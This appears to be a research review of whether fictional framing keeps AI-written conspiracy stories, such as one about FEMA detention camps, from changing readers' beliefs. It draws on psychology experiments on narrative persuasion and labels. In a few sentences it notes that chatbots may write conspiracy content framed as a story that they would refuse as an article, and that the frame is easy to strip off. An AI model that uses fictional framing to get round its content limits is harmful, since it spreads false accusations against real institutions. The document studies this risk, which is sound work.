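# Does fictional framing stop AI-generated conspiracy content from changing beliefs?

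## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Fictional framing means presenting a text as invented, for example by calling it a short story, adding a disclaimer or asking for "a story" in the first place. It matters for AI chatbots because two requests that look different can produce the same persuasive material. One user might ask a chatbot for an article arguing that FEMA, the US government's disaster-relief agency, is hiding a network of detention camps for dissidents. The camps are an old, baseless rumour about a real agency, so the chatbot may refuse or add corrections. Another user might ask for a short story in which a retired FEMA engineer makes the same case to a doubting daughter. AI companies' rules are often more lenient about this second request, yet the engineer's speech could repeat every argument in the article word for word.

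The leniency rests on the assumption that people who know a text is fiction will not carry its claims over into their beliefs about the world. No known experiment tests this directly. A direct test would label randomly chosen copies of an AI-written conspiracy story as fiction, leave the rest unlabeled, and then measure what readers believe. The existing tests are partial, and most use human-written stories, so any answer has to combine their results.

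### Three separate questions

Asking whether a fictional frame makes conspiracy content safe runs together three things.

- Does the frame change what the model will write? Anyone can check this by sending both versions of a request and comparing the results.
- Does the frame change what a reader who sees it comes to believe? Only research on people can settle this.
- Does the frame stay attached when someone shares the text? That depends on what people do with texts, and on which parts of a text survive copying.

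Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, the FEMA story might not change the beliefs of readers who see it labeled "fiction" at all, but the engineer's speech could still mislead many people once someone pastes it into a post without the label.

The requester is the person who asks the AI for the text, and the reader is the person who later reads it. If they are the same person, the reader knows about the fictional frame because they supplied it. Otherwise, the reader knows only what comes with the text. A requester may ask for a story because the fictional part is easy to remove afterwards.

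### Conspiracy theories, frames and paratexts

A conspiracy theory explains an event or situation as the result of a powerful group's secret plot. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* (Adornetti, 2023) uses a definition from the psychologists Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton, under which the alleged plot "is of public interest, but not public knowledge". *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) follows the philosopher Brian Keeley in requiring that the plotters also be malevolent. Neither definition requires the theory to be false. In the summer of 1972, the claim that the White House was covering up its links to the Watergate burglary was a conspiracy theory, and it was true. Most theories that psychologists study, though, are false or unsupported.

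Conspiracy fiction is a story, film or role-play in which the conspiracy is real. The character who believes in it usually turns out to be right and the sceptic wrong, whereas in the real dispute over FEMA camps, the sceptics are right.

A fictional frame is any signal that a text is invented. Many such signals are paratexts, the literary theorist Gérard Genette's term for the information around a text that people use to identify what kind of text it is, such as the word "novel" on a cover, a "news report" heading or a disclaimer. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, apply the term to films and computer games as well as books. Other signals are not paratexts. The request for a story is normally left in the chat when the text is copied elsewhere. Invented characters and dialogue are more likely to be copied with the text, though an excerpt consisting only of the engineer's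 arguments may contain neither.

Fiction also differs from lying, even when the sentences are identical. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) defines fictional information as a product of imagination that the person remembering it believes to be "decoupled from the real world", meaning that nobody intends it to be checked against the facts. The definition excludes lies and fake news, which are meant to be about the real world. By that definition, someone who requests the FEMA story to post it as a whistleblower's testimony is preparing a lie, even if the request called it fiction.

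### Why people learn from fiction at all

Isberner et al. (2018) find the persuasive power of stories striking because many stories make no claim to be accurate. But novels contain a lot of true information. A thriller set in Washington will generally put the Capitol and the White House in the right places, so a reader who has never visited can learn some geography from it. Gander and colleagues describe a fictional work as a hierarchy in which real and invented events can involve real and invented people, who in turn have real and invented characteristics. Physical causes in novels mostly work as they do in real life, and characters get jealous or frightened for recognisable reasons.

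Learning from such a book is therefore usually sensible, since a reader who discarded everything in it would lose a good deal of accurate information. But it is hard to sort the contents item by item, because the label on the cover applies to the whole book.

People do part of this sorting by the kind of claim. According to Green and Appel, readers most readily adopt general assertions, which do not depend on the story's setting, and are much less likely to adopt details specific to its world. Someone watching a political drama may form a view on a policy without supposing that the actor's character is president. A conspiracy story about a real agency is harder to sort this way. The engineer is plainly invented, and the claim that governments sometimes build secret facilities is general and true. But the camps are both part of the plot and an allegation against a real institution, and a reader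 needs outside knowledge to tell that they are invented. The lack of public evidence does not help the reader decide, because in the story, the plotters hid everything.

### How a story might change beliefs, and what a label could do about it

Narrative persuasion is any change in real-world beliefs, attitudes or behaviour that a story causes. Psychologists have several explanations for it. More than one may be correct, but they lead to different predictions about how much a label should help if the reader sees it before the story.

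**Transportation** is absorption in a story, with attention, feeling and mental imagery focused on its events. A transported reader does less counterarguing, or silently raising objections ("but who would have built these camps, and why has nobody photographed one?"), because objecting takes attention, which is on the story. Adornetti adds, following the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, that absorbed readers may be less aware of facts they already know that contradict the story. On this account, a label read beforehand should have little effect, because people often get absorbed in stories they know are invented. Nera and colleagues describe a related theory, the narrative engagement model, in which inconsistency or implausibility can disturb absorption, but the fact that a story is invented need not. The label would help only by making readers more watchful, and it could make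 them less watchful if people relax their scrutiny of something they expect to be entertainment.

Readers who argue less with a story do not necessarily believe its claims. Green and Appel point out that absorbed readers may keep arguing with a character who promotes something harmful, even while they accept the story as a whole. The FEMA story's effect on beliefs should therefore depend on whether it ends with the engineer vindicated or with the daughter finding out that he made it up.

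**Source monitoring** means working out where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the framework that later researchers have mostly used, and includes the "incorporation of fiction into fact" among the phenomena it bears on. People infer a source from whatever details they still remember, such as the look of the page or the room they were sitting in. If those details are weak, they may recall a fictional character's argument and attribute it to a documentary. Gander and colleagues stress the difference between reading and remembering. Someone who recalls a fact from a book of fairy tales months later no longer has the title in view. Repeated encounters make the source harder to identify, because the information becomes general knowledge with no particular origin. Chatbots may make it harder too, because a story and a factual answer appear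 in the same window and typeface, which leaves less to distinguish the two memories than a paperback and a newspaper would.

This account predicts that a label works well at first but becomes less effective over time. If people remember the arguments longer than the reason for discounting them, the story's influence may even grow, which psychologists call the sleeper effect.

Gander and colleagues think source monitoring explains only part of how people tell fact from fiction. Since a novel can contain both facts and inventions, a reader might remember that the FEMA claim came from a story and still not know whether the author made it up. People also know that unicorns are fictional without remembering a source for it.

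**Acceptance before rejection** is a theory that the psychologist Daniel Gilbert developed in the early 1990s and that philosophers associate with Spinoza. It holds that people initially accept a claim in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes more effort. The rival view, associated with Descartes, is that people first understand a claim and only then judge it. If Gilbert is right, a fiction label cannot prevent the initial acceptance, even when the reader sees it beforehand. It can only give the reader a reason to reject the claim afterwards, which a tired or distracted reader may never do. If the Cartesian view is right, the same label could keep the reader from ever believing the claim. Steinberg notes that researchers have disputed Gilbert's theory for decades, so it is not strong evidence on its own. Gander and colleagues adopt the milder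 view that people take information as factual by default unless something indicates that it is fictional. On that view, an early label could do far more to prevent belief.

**Partial separation** is the idea that people store fictional information somewhat apart from the rest of what they know. Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, proposed that readers form "hybrid representations", which can influence judgments about the real world but keep some mark of belonging to fiction. Gander and colleagues suggest that this mark forms when people take in something they believe is fictional and link it in memory to the concept of fiction. The link lets adults know that Santa Claus is fictional without recalling who told them or reasoning about whether reindeer can fly. Each item is linked separately, so a reader can remember some parts of a book as fiction and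 others as fact.

This account is the most favourable to labels, because the label is present when the link forms. Labels can still fail in two ways. Inattention during reading can leave the link weak or missing, and the reader has to decide which items to mark, because the words "a short story" indicate that something in the text is invented but not what. Readers can reason that fantastic things such as dragons do not exist even if they forget the book, but this reasoning will not rule out a hidden government programme, which breaks no law of nature.

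Gander and colleagues also allow that fiction may influence readers without their noticing. Someone may correctly describe a cartoon as fiction and still absorb the idea that violence does little harm. Similarly, a reader of conspiracy fiction might reject the claim about FEMA camps if asked, yet have become a little more suspicious of government agencies in general.

### How researchers measure a change in belief

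Most researchers measure belief by asking people how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements concern a specific theory, such as that FEMA runs secret camps. Others concern conspiracy mentality, a person's general tendency to explain events by secret plots. For example, one item on a common scale is that many important things happen without the public being informed. A story could change answers to one kind of statement but not the other. Researchers who study false facts planted in stories usually give people a quiz and count how often they give the story's wrong answer.

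Researchers need something to compare a rating with, so they randomly assign people to read the story or to join a control group, which reads something unrelated or answers the questions before seeing the story. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but two small groups can still differ by chance. Adornetti therefore recommends measuring both groups before and after, to show how much each group changed. But people who have just answered questions about secret camps may guess what the story is for.

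To compare studies that use different scales, researchers express the difference in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The usual statistic is Cohen's d:

d = (average of the story group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the control group averages 3.2 on the FEMA question, the story group averages 3.8, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d = (3.8 − 3.2) ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the story group agrees more strongly than about 66% of the control group. The same d could result from many people moving slightly or a few moving a long way. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but usage varies (Nera and colleagues call 0.5 small), so the number is more informative than the label.

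Comparing people who read a labelled story with people who read no story shows whether the story still persuades despite the label. To measure how much the label reduces persuasion, a study also needs a group that reads the same story without it. If the unlabelled FEMA story produced d = 0.4 and the labelled one 0.1, the label would have removed three-quarters of the effect; if both produced 0.4, it would have had no effect. A study that questions people only straight after reading also can't show whether they forget the label three weeks later.

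Finally, a study can miss an effect that exists. With 40 people in each of two groups and the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers have about a 60% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations. For a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the chance is about 14%.

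## Short stories that planted false facts

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have planted false statements in short stories and checked whether readers repeat them afterwards. Readers know the stories are fiction, but that does not keep them from believing false claims about minor facts. They repeat the errors even when they knew the right answer beforehand or were warned before reading.

### The standard experiment

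Most of the studies follow roughly this procedure:

1. The researchers pick facts that some people know and others don't, and write each one into a story in three versions. In the true version, a character wants to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. In the false version, he wants to cross the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean. The neutral version mentions the world's largest ocean without naming it.
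2. Each participant reads a mixture of true, false and neutral sentences. Different participants get different versions of the same fact, so a difference in their answers can't be due to one fact being harder than another.
3. For a few minutes the participants do something unrelated, such as sorting digits, so that the story is no longer fresh in their minds.
4. They take a general knowledge test. Some questions cover the planted facts ("What is the world's largest ocean?") and the rest have nothing to do with the stories. The instructions often ask people to leave a question blank if they don't know the answer.

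The neutral version is the control, because it shows how often people make the same mistake without the story's help. In an experiment from 2022, 72 undergraduates read two stories containing 24 such facts. Averaged over all the facts, they answered as follows:

| Version in the story | Correct answer | The false version's answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| Neutral | 30.6% | 4.6% |
| False | 21.2% | 36.5% |

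Readers left most of the remaining questions blank. Reading a false sentence made people about eight times as likely to give the false answer, although nobody had asked them to guess. Reading a true sentence raised the rate of correct answers by about 21 percentage points, so people also pick up true facts from stories.

The false sentences raised the rate of false answers by about 32 points but lowered the rate of correct answers by only about 9. On balance, most of the added false answers replaced blanks or other mistakes, and a smaller share replaced answers people would have gotten right.

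### What readers take away from a story

*The Representation of Fictional Information*, the first of these studies, tested broader claims than the names of oceans. Gerrig and Prentice had people read a long story whose characters discuss real-world topics and say things like "brushing your teeth causes gum disease". In the first experiment, the fictional claims affected readers' judgments about what is true, and even people who judged correctly could take longer to do so. In the second, readers' memory of the fictional information still showed signs of being separate from the rest of their knowledge, so Gerrig and Prentice proposed the "hybrid representations" described above.

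The quiz version of the experiment comes largely from *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003). In its three experiments, reading stories made people more likely to give the facts in them as quiz answers, whether those facts were obscure or better known, right or wrong. Reading the stories more than once increased the effect.

The researchers also asked people where their answers came from. The readers knew they had used the stories, but they became more likely to believe that they had known the "facts" before the experiment, including false answers that people rarely give unless they have read the story.

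This casts doubt on the idea that fiction misleads people mainly because they forget where they read something. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, conclude that the effect does not depend on forgetting the source. They say people generally tend to treat a claim as true if it comes to mind easily, as a recently read claim does. A reader who thinks "the story mentioned it, but I knew that anyway" has no reason to discount the claim. Someone who had once vaguely heard of FEMA camps could easily think this after reading the engineer's speech. A fiction label would not correct that belief, because the label concerns only the story.

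The effect of time is less clear. When Marsh and colleagues tested people again after a week, the stories most strongly influenced answers to questions that people had also answered in the first session. Giving an answer seems to have helped people remember it, whether it was right or wrong. In 2007, the psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter asked people to judge whether claims were true instead of giving them a quiz. They found that a story's false claims became more persuasive over two weeks, which fits the sleeper effect.

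#### Knowing the right answer

Stories can mislead even people who already know the right answer. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) gave people a general knowledge test, then two weeks later had them read stories with errors in them and take the test again. Some who had correctly answered "Pacific" the first time now wrote "Atlantic". The stories affected known facts as much as unknown ones, and affected even answers people had first given with the highest level of confidence. Marsh and Yang report the same effect when people show that they know the answer just ten minutes before reading.

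People can have the knowledge that would expose an error and not use it. Marsh and Yang compare this to the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer without noticing that the question should say Noah. Letting small slips pass makes sense in conversation, where they are common, and readers seem to extend the same tolerance to stories.

#### Claims the story never states

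Readers also learn things that a story only implies. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, wrote pairs of references that led to a conclusion only if the reader combined them. For example, one sentence might put a character in the capital of Australia, and a later one might have her walk past the Sydney Opera House. The story never states that Sydney is the capital (it is Canberra), but a reader can infer it. Butler and colleagues found that readers drew and kept both true and false conclusions. It made no difference whether the references were next to each other or many sentences apart.

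A conspiracy story could work the same way. If the engineer mentions fenced rail yards on one page and says ten pages later that FEMA owns them, readers may infer the camps themselves. A check only for explicit false statements would flag neither page.

#### Replications

Researchers have replicated the basic finding many times, though often with students. *Learning facts from fiction* (Marsh, Balota and Roediger, 2005), a follow-up, also found it in healthy older adults. Salovich, Imundo and Rapp (2022) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world*. They wrote 39 scenes of 125 to 150 words and recruited Americans online, including groups matched to the US census. In each scene, someone makes a true or false claim during an everyday conversation. Reading a false claim led to more wrong judgments than reading nothing on the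 subject, and reading a true claim led to fewer. False claims also made people less confident in their correct judgments and more confident in their wrong ones.

The effect can't require much absorption, because nobody gets deeply absorbed in a 150-word conversation between neighbours. The claims were also less trivial than those in the older quizzes; one was that a flu shot can give you the flu.

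### Warnings, and why they fail

If readers simply don't think to look for errors, telling them there are some should help. *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) tested this in three experiments.

In the first, they warned some students, either before or after the reading, that the stories contained errors. Neither warning reduced the students' reliance on the stories.

The second experiment tested whether warned readers were too busy following the plot to act on the warning. Every student got the warning. Some read stories written for American 6th-graders (aged about 11), and others read stories for 12th-graders (aged about 17). The easier text should have left students more attention for spotting errors, but it did not reduce the number of false facts they learned from the stories.

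In the third, students had to press a key each time they detected an error, which reduced the effect but did not remove it. According to Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, readers later repeated about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading. Since that rate is low, most of the remaining influence probably came from errors they never noticed.

The first experiment is the most relevant to fictional framing, because a "fiction" label is a weaker version of the same warning. Someone who asks a chatbot for a conspiracy story is also in much the same position as a warned student.

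#### Caution and accuracy

A general warning can make readers more cautious without making them any more accurate. Suppose a story makes ten true statements and ten false ones, all new to the reader, who would normally believe seven of each. After a warning she becomes stricter and believes four of each. She has avoided three false beliefs, but she has also rejected three true statements. A simple measure of her accuracy is:

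discrimination = share of true statements believed − share of false statements believed

Before the warning this is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and afterwards it is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so she is no better at telling the two kinds apart. To improve, she would have to compare individual statements with things she knows, and the warning doesn't help her do that.

In Marsh and Fazio's experiment, the warning did not reduce the number of errors students repeated. This may be partly because the test questions didn't mention the story. A question such as "What is the world's largest ocean?" doesn't remind people of the warning, and the first answer that comes to mind may be the one they read a few minutes earlier.

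Warnings work better in eyewitness experiments, where people watch an event, receive misleading information about it, and then describe what they saw. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026) cites many studies in which a warning reduced the influence of the misleading information, even when the warning came after it. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (2025) adds that warnings are more effective if they identify the misleading details or explain how misleading information affects memory. After a warning, eyewitnesses can rely on their separate memory of the event, whereas readers of a story about secret camps have no such memory.

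Some instructions before reading can help. Salovich and Rapp found that readers were less influenced by errors if they had first thought about their own susceptibility to false information. This requires more of readers than a label does, because it gives them something to think about before they begin.

#### Attention without judgment

Several other attempts to help readers made things worse. People repeated more of a story's errors when it was presented more slowly, even though they had more time to catch them. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) printed some of the phrases that needed checking in red, so readers only had to decide whether they were correct. Readers were then more likely to give the story's errors as answers, even where the errors contradicted well-known facts.

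Red type and slow presentation make people notice a phrase without making them judge whether it is true. Noticing a phrase makes it easier to remember, so people who never decide that it is false remember the error better. A disclaimer that draws attention to a particular allegation ("the camps in this story are a real rumour") might have the same effect if it doesn't state that the rumour is false.

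Making readers judge each claim works much better than key-pressing. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) gave 28 students a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters discuss 16 general claims, such as whether seat belts save lives. Other students had picked the true version of these claims about 92% of the time, so most readers should have known which versions were true. The readers still made twice as many wrong judgments after the false versions as after the true ones. In further experiments, the researchers asked readers to correct the errors as they read. This reduced the mistakes substantially, whereas the researchers describe the earlier reduction from key-pressing as slight.

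Outside fiction, people similarly rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024) reports surveys of about 2,200 people in India and the Philippines, some of whom first rated how interesting headlines were. They later judged the false headlines they had already seen to be 4% to 7% more accurate than new ones. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust across contexts of low and high advertising exposure* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which the effect disappeared when people had to judge a statement's accuracy the first time they saw it. One explanation is that judging accuracy leads people to store a "true" or "false" tag with the statement.

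Checking also has drawbacks. Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, found that students who checked the truth of study material took significantly longer than those who only studied it, and became more likely to think false information was true. The material was not fiction, so the result may not apply to stories. But few people would correct a thriller line by line anyway. Marsh and Yang don't consider marking errors or proofreading realistic remedies, and point out that people mostly read and watch things for entertainment.

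### Absorption, narrators and settings

Fazio, Dolan and Marsh (2015), in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, compared a coherent story with a matched list of sentences containing the same errors. Readers found the story more engaging, but in both experiments they picked up more errors from the list. This suggests that absorption in a story is not the main reason readers pick up false facts.

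The researchers think a story makes people focus on how events fit together, so they pay less attention to details that matter little to the plot, while a list makes them process each sentence separately. To test this, they had some people fill in missing letters while reading, which makes readers attend to individual words. This increased the errors people took from the story but made no difference for the list.

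The planted facts were incidental to the plot, which drew attention away from them, but in a conspiracy story the false claim is the plot. To work out how the events fit together, readers have to think about who built the camps, who hid them and why, so the same process could make the claim more memorable. Nobody has tested this by comparing a central falsehood with an incidental one in the same story. The weaker effect on incidental facts is therefore not good evidence that stories are a safer way to present conspiracy theories than lists of claims.

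#### Who makes the claim

The 2022 experiment with the 24 facts mainly tested whether a narrator's reliability matters. Each student read one story told by a reliable narrator and one told by a forgetful, irresponsible narrator. Students gave the false answer 40.6% of the time when the reliable narrator had supplied it and 32.3% when the unreliable one had. Nearly all of the difference came from a story whose unreliable narrator was a careless medical student. In the other story, the unreliable narrator was more eccentric than ignorant, and the difference was only 2.8 percentage points. Doubts about a narrator's knowledge of the subject may matter more than doubts about their character.

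A second experiment, with 52 students, focused on the narrator's expertise. A full page at the start introduced the narrator, Wanda, either as an intelligent woman with an excellent memory or as an absent-minded one who often left out or invented details, and the story kept reminding readers which she was. False answers fell from 53.4% with the credible Wanda to 39.4% with the absent-minded one, and correct answers to the same questions rose from 13.2% to 25.1%. In a third experiment, 105 students made quick true-or-false judgments. They accepted 70.9% of the credible narrator's false claims and 57.6% of the non-credible narrator's.

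Readers evidently can take account of who is speaking, but in each of the first two experiments, the less credible narrator reduced the story's effect on false answers by only about a quarter. Students in the second experiment trusted the absent-minded Wanda far less than the other narrator (3.27 against 5.11 on a 7-point scale), but still repeated her false answers to almost two in five of the questions. The text kept showing how little she knew, which is more warning than a fiction label gives, so a single notice at the start may achieve less. Sparks and Rapp found in 2011 that a preface describing a minor character as untrustworthy usually didn't change what readers inferred from that character's testimony.

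Conspiracy fiction usually does the opposite of what helped here, because the accuser is typically an insider with relevant expertise, like the retired FEMA engineer. Making him incompetent might protect readers a little, but the story would no longer be the persuasive one the user asked for.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar settings

Rapp and colleagues have found that readers rely less on a story's false facts when its setting is unrealistic, as in fantasy and science fiction. The setting may help readers remember where a claim came from, or make them more likely to question it. Conspiracy stories set in the present, with real agencies and places, lack this safeguard.

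Familiarity with a story's setting can also help readers resist false claims. In *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) gave students stories containing weak, unsupported claims, set either at their own school or at a different one. The claims influenced only the students whose story was set at the other school. The researchers had expected this because they thought students who knew the setting would examine the story closely enough to reject its claims. By that reasoning, people who have worked at FEMA should be among the hardest to persuade with the camp story, but most readers know little about the agency.

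### From trivia to accusations

The findings are strong for the kind of claim researchers usually plant. Most of these claims are minor facts, such as which ocean is larger, that don't affect anyone's reputation or politics, so readers have no reason to resist them. An accusation that a government agency is secretly building prison camps differs in several ways, some of which could make readers more likely to believe it and others less likely.

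Readers are unlikely to miss an accusation at the centre of a plot the way they miss a wrong capital city, and Marsh and Yang note that people become less tolerant of errors as the errors become more blatant. If stories mislead readers mostly through errors they don't notice, conspiracy fiction should be less persuasive than the quiz results suggest.

In the correction experiments, though, noticing a claim helped readers because they already knew the truth and could use it once prompted. Nearly everyone knows that seat belts save lives, but few people have comparable knowledge of what FEMA owns.

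People also have a stake in whether a conspiracy claim is true. Marsh and Yang observe that neutral trivia is unlikely to provoke motivated reasoning, which is interpreting evidence to suit what one already thinks, and suggest that knowledge may protect people even less on partisan subjects. They cite a study of the 2003 Iraq war in which Americans were more likely than Germans to keep relying on reports that the press had retracted, even when they knew of the retraction. *More than true or false*, a 2026 study of disputed scientific claims, lists agreement with what a person already has in mind as one of the cues people use to judge truth intuitively. The camp story should therefore be more convincing to people who already distrust the government, and might have no effect on those who trust it. The average effect across both groups could be small even if the story changed the first group's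 beliefs considerably.

The quiz is also an imperfect measure of belief, because someone who writes "Atlantic" may be giving the first answer that occurred to them and might withdraw it if asked whether they were sure. Rapp and colleagues came closer to measuring belief by asking whether each statement was "true in everyday life", and the stories still had an effect. But agreeing in a laboratory that seat belts don't save lives, a few minutes after reading the claim, is very different from accusing real people of a crime.

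An October 2025 article listed on Duke University's *Elizabeth J. Marsh* page reports that people use memories of fiction to imagine situations they have never experienced. Hardly anyone has seen a government cover-up from the inside, so films and novels may supply much of what people picture when they hear about one, and a quiz with right and wrong answers would not measure that.

All the readers in these experiments knew they were reading fiction. The results therefore show that a story can influence readers despite its fictional framing, but not how much the framing weakened that influence.

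## One story presented as news, as fiction or as a hoax

Some experiments have tested the effect of labels by giving people the same text under different ones. In most of them, readers who think a story is fiction end up with much the same beliefs as readers who think it is news. Telling readers that the story is a hoax weakens its effect without removing it. However, none of the stories contains a conspiracy theory, and most of the experiments are too small to rule out that a fiction label slightly weakens a story's effect.

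### News, fiction or a dream

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) reports four experiments of this kind. The first three used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The story comes from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die* and describes a real killing.

In the first experiment, 97 students read the story in one of two forms. One was set in newspaper columns, with a notice saying that the events were recent and that the *Akron Beacon Journal*, an Ohio daily, had reported them. The other was laid out like a literary magazine, with a notice calling it a short story and saying that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The students then gave their views on matters the story bears on but never discusses, such as whether psychiatric patients should be free to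 leave their institution during the day and how likely a stabbing is at an Ohio mall. The label made no significant difference to these beliefs, to the students' absorption in the story or to their opinion of the girl.

The second experiment (69 students) and the third (274) printed the label at the top of every page. The third added a label that Green and Brock expected to seem even further from reality than a short story. It described the events as "a physician's dream", published in the proceedings of a conference on dreams. Across all the students, the dream version was about as persuasive as the short story and newspaper versions.

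In each of these three experiments, about a third of the students later gave the wrong answer, or none, when asked whether the story was true. The most common mistake was to say that a story labelled as fiction had really happened. Some students may not have noticed the label, and others may have thought the question asked for their own opinion. Green and Brock also suggest that source monitoring failed, because vivid, concrete details make a remembered story resemble a remembered event.

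The fourth experiment dealt with this by having students circle the correct label before they read the story. It used a gentler story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on an iceberg and refuse to harm each other. Afterwards, 1 of the 84 students who got it as fiction misreported the label, as did 10 of the 81 who got it as a historical account. The story strengthened beliefs about loyalty and friendship, which averaged 4.75 on a 7-point scale among its readers and 4.50 in the control groups (d = 0.4). The label again had no detectable effect.

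Green and Brock did find an effect when they gave some students a different instruction, to look for words that a fourth-grader (aged about 9) wouldn't understand. These students were less absorbed in the story, and their beliefs moved less towards it (4.65, against 4.86 for students who read normally). This fits the idea that persuasion depends on how people read, which a label at the top of the page may not change.

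In Strange and Leung's *How anecdotal accounts in news and in fiction can influence judgments* (1999), 95 people read either no story or one of two accounts of individuals, presented as news or as fiction. According to Green and Brock, the two accounts led readers to different views about who is responsible when students drop out of school, and the difference depended on how engaged readers were. Appel and Maleckar's *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (2012) counts this among several studies in which a story was no more persuasive as news than as fiction.

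The same seems to hold for a plain argument. In *Fact versus fiction labeling*, Green, Garst and colleagues (2006) gave 392 students a speech described as either real or a dramatic creation. This resembles reading only the engineer's speech from the FEMA story. The paper reports that speeches labelled as fact were no more persuasive than those labelled as fiction, although the label did affect how critically some students read. Those who don't especially enjoy thinking hard examined the speech more critically if they believed it was real. When the subject affected them personally, they were critical under either label.

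A fiction label therefore gives readers a reason to trust the content less, but it may lead some of them to check it less carefully. If these opposite effects are about equally strong, the label will appear to do nothing.

### When readers know the story is a lie

A dream or a short story can still contain truths, so neither label gives readers a strong reason to reject what they read. Appel and Maleckar tested the label "fake", which does give them one. They define a fake story as one whose events never happened, although its author claimed at some point that they did, such as an online hoax that now circulates with a note that it is untrue.

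They first checked what the labels mean to ordinary readers. In their Study 1, 135 students rated what they would expect from a news story, a fictional story and a fake one, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Expectation | News | Fiction | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is trustworthy | 4.15 | 2.71 | 1.70 |
| The information is useful in everyday life | 4.41 | 3.14 | 2.26 |
| I can become immersed in the story | 3.50 | 4.23 | 2.79 |
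| The story will be entertaining | 3.36 | 4.39 | 3.44 |

The students trusted fiction much less than news, but they expected to become more absorbed in fiction. Their answers rule out one explanation for the earlier results, that readers see no difference between fact and fiction.

Study 2 was the experiment. Appel and Maleckar recruited 186 adults from a British online panel, with an average age of 31. Most read a shortened "Murder at the Mall" after an introduction that presented it as non-fiction, fiction or fake, and the next page repeated the label in bold capitals. A control group read another story by Nuland that had nothing to do with crime or psychiatric patients. Everyone then rated five statements about how dangerous psychiatric patients are, on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher score means a more negative view:

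| Story and label | Readers | Average belief | d compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control story | 70 | 3.90 | – |
| Murder story as non-fiction | 36 | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Murder story as fiction | 40 | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Murder story as fake | 40 | 4.46 | 0.59 |

The story was persuasive under every label. Readers who thought it was fiction were persuaded slightly more than those who thought it was true, but that difference could easily be chance. Calling the story fake rather than fiction reduced its effect by nearly half, from 1.04 points above the control group to 0.56. This difference was statistically significant, but the one between the fake and non-fiction labels was not.

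People who had just read twice that a story was a lie still viewed psychiatric patients more negatively than people who had read something else.

#### Why the fake label worked better

Appel and Maleckar explain the difference in belief by transportation, meaning how absorbed readers are in a story. Readers of the "fake" version were less absorbed (3.85 on a 7-point scale) than readers of the fiction (4.28) or non-fiction (4.41) versions. A statistical analysis suggested that this accounted for part of the difference in belief between the fiction and fake versions. If so, the fake label worked partly by making readers less absorbed, whereas a fiction label has little effect on absorption.

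The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The researchers measured absorption but did not manipulate it, so something else about the fake label could have lowered both absorption and belief. Their estimate of how much of the difference in belief was due to absorption was also very imprecise, ranging from almost none to nearly all of it.

They also measured two personality traits. One was *need for affect*, a person's tendency to seek out emotional situations. The story had a stronger effect on people who scored higher on it. Compared with the control story, it raised belief by about 1.3 points for people one standard deviation above average and by about 0.5 points for people one standard deviation below.

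*Need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, did not change how persuasive the story was overall, but it did change whether the label mattered. Among people high in this trait, the version labeled fake produced beliefs roughly 0.9 points lower than the version labeled non-fiction, while people low in it showed no detectable difference. People who enjoy reasoning evidently make more use of a warning that a story is a lie.

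#### What the label was about

The beliefs in this experiment were general, while the label concerned only the events in the story. A reader can consistently think that this murder never happened and that psychiatric patients are dangerous. Calling the story "fake" removes one piece of evidence for the second belief but doesn't contradict it.

A conspiracy story is different, because labelling the FEMA story a hoax contradicts the claim it might lead people to believe, that the camps exist. A hoax label might therefore work better on that claim than it did here, while doing little about a general lesson such as "government agencies hide things". A fiction label is less direct, since it leaves open whether the camps are invented.

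### Evidence that labels do matter

Some results are hard to reconcile with the idea that labels make no difference at all. *Amazing but true* (2014) reports three studies in which people read story synopses, short pieces from two popular websites, or narratives about relationships and war, labelled either as fiction or as non-fiction. The paper is mainly about enjoyment, and finds that readers preferred stories with a non-fiction label. But its results also suggest that readers rely more on factual stories when they update their picture of the world, as common sense would predict.

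Green and Brock's data also contain hints of this. Among students who remembered the label correctly, those who had read the "news" version in the second experiment held more restrictive views about psychiatric patients than those who had read the "fiction" version (95.7 against 84.5, on a scale from 0 to 120), and agreed more that crime doesn't pay. The third experiment found a similar gap in views about psychiatric patients, 98.3 against 88.7, which fell just short of significance. Readers of the "dream" scored 95.2, closer to the news readers than to the fiction readers, which is odd if the effect depends on how far a label is from reality. In the first experiment, the only significant difference was in the opposite direction, with fiction readers rating violence as more likely.

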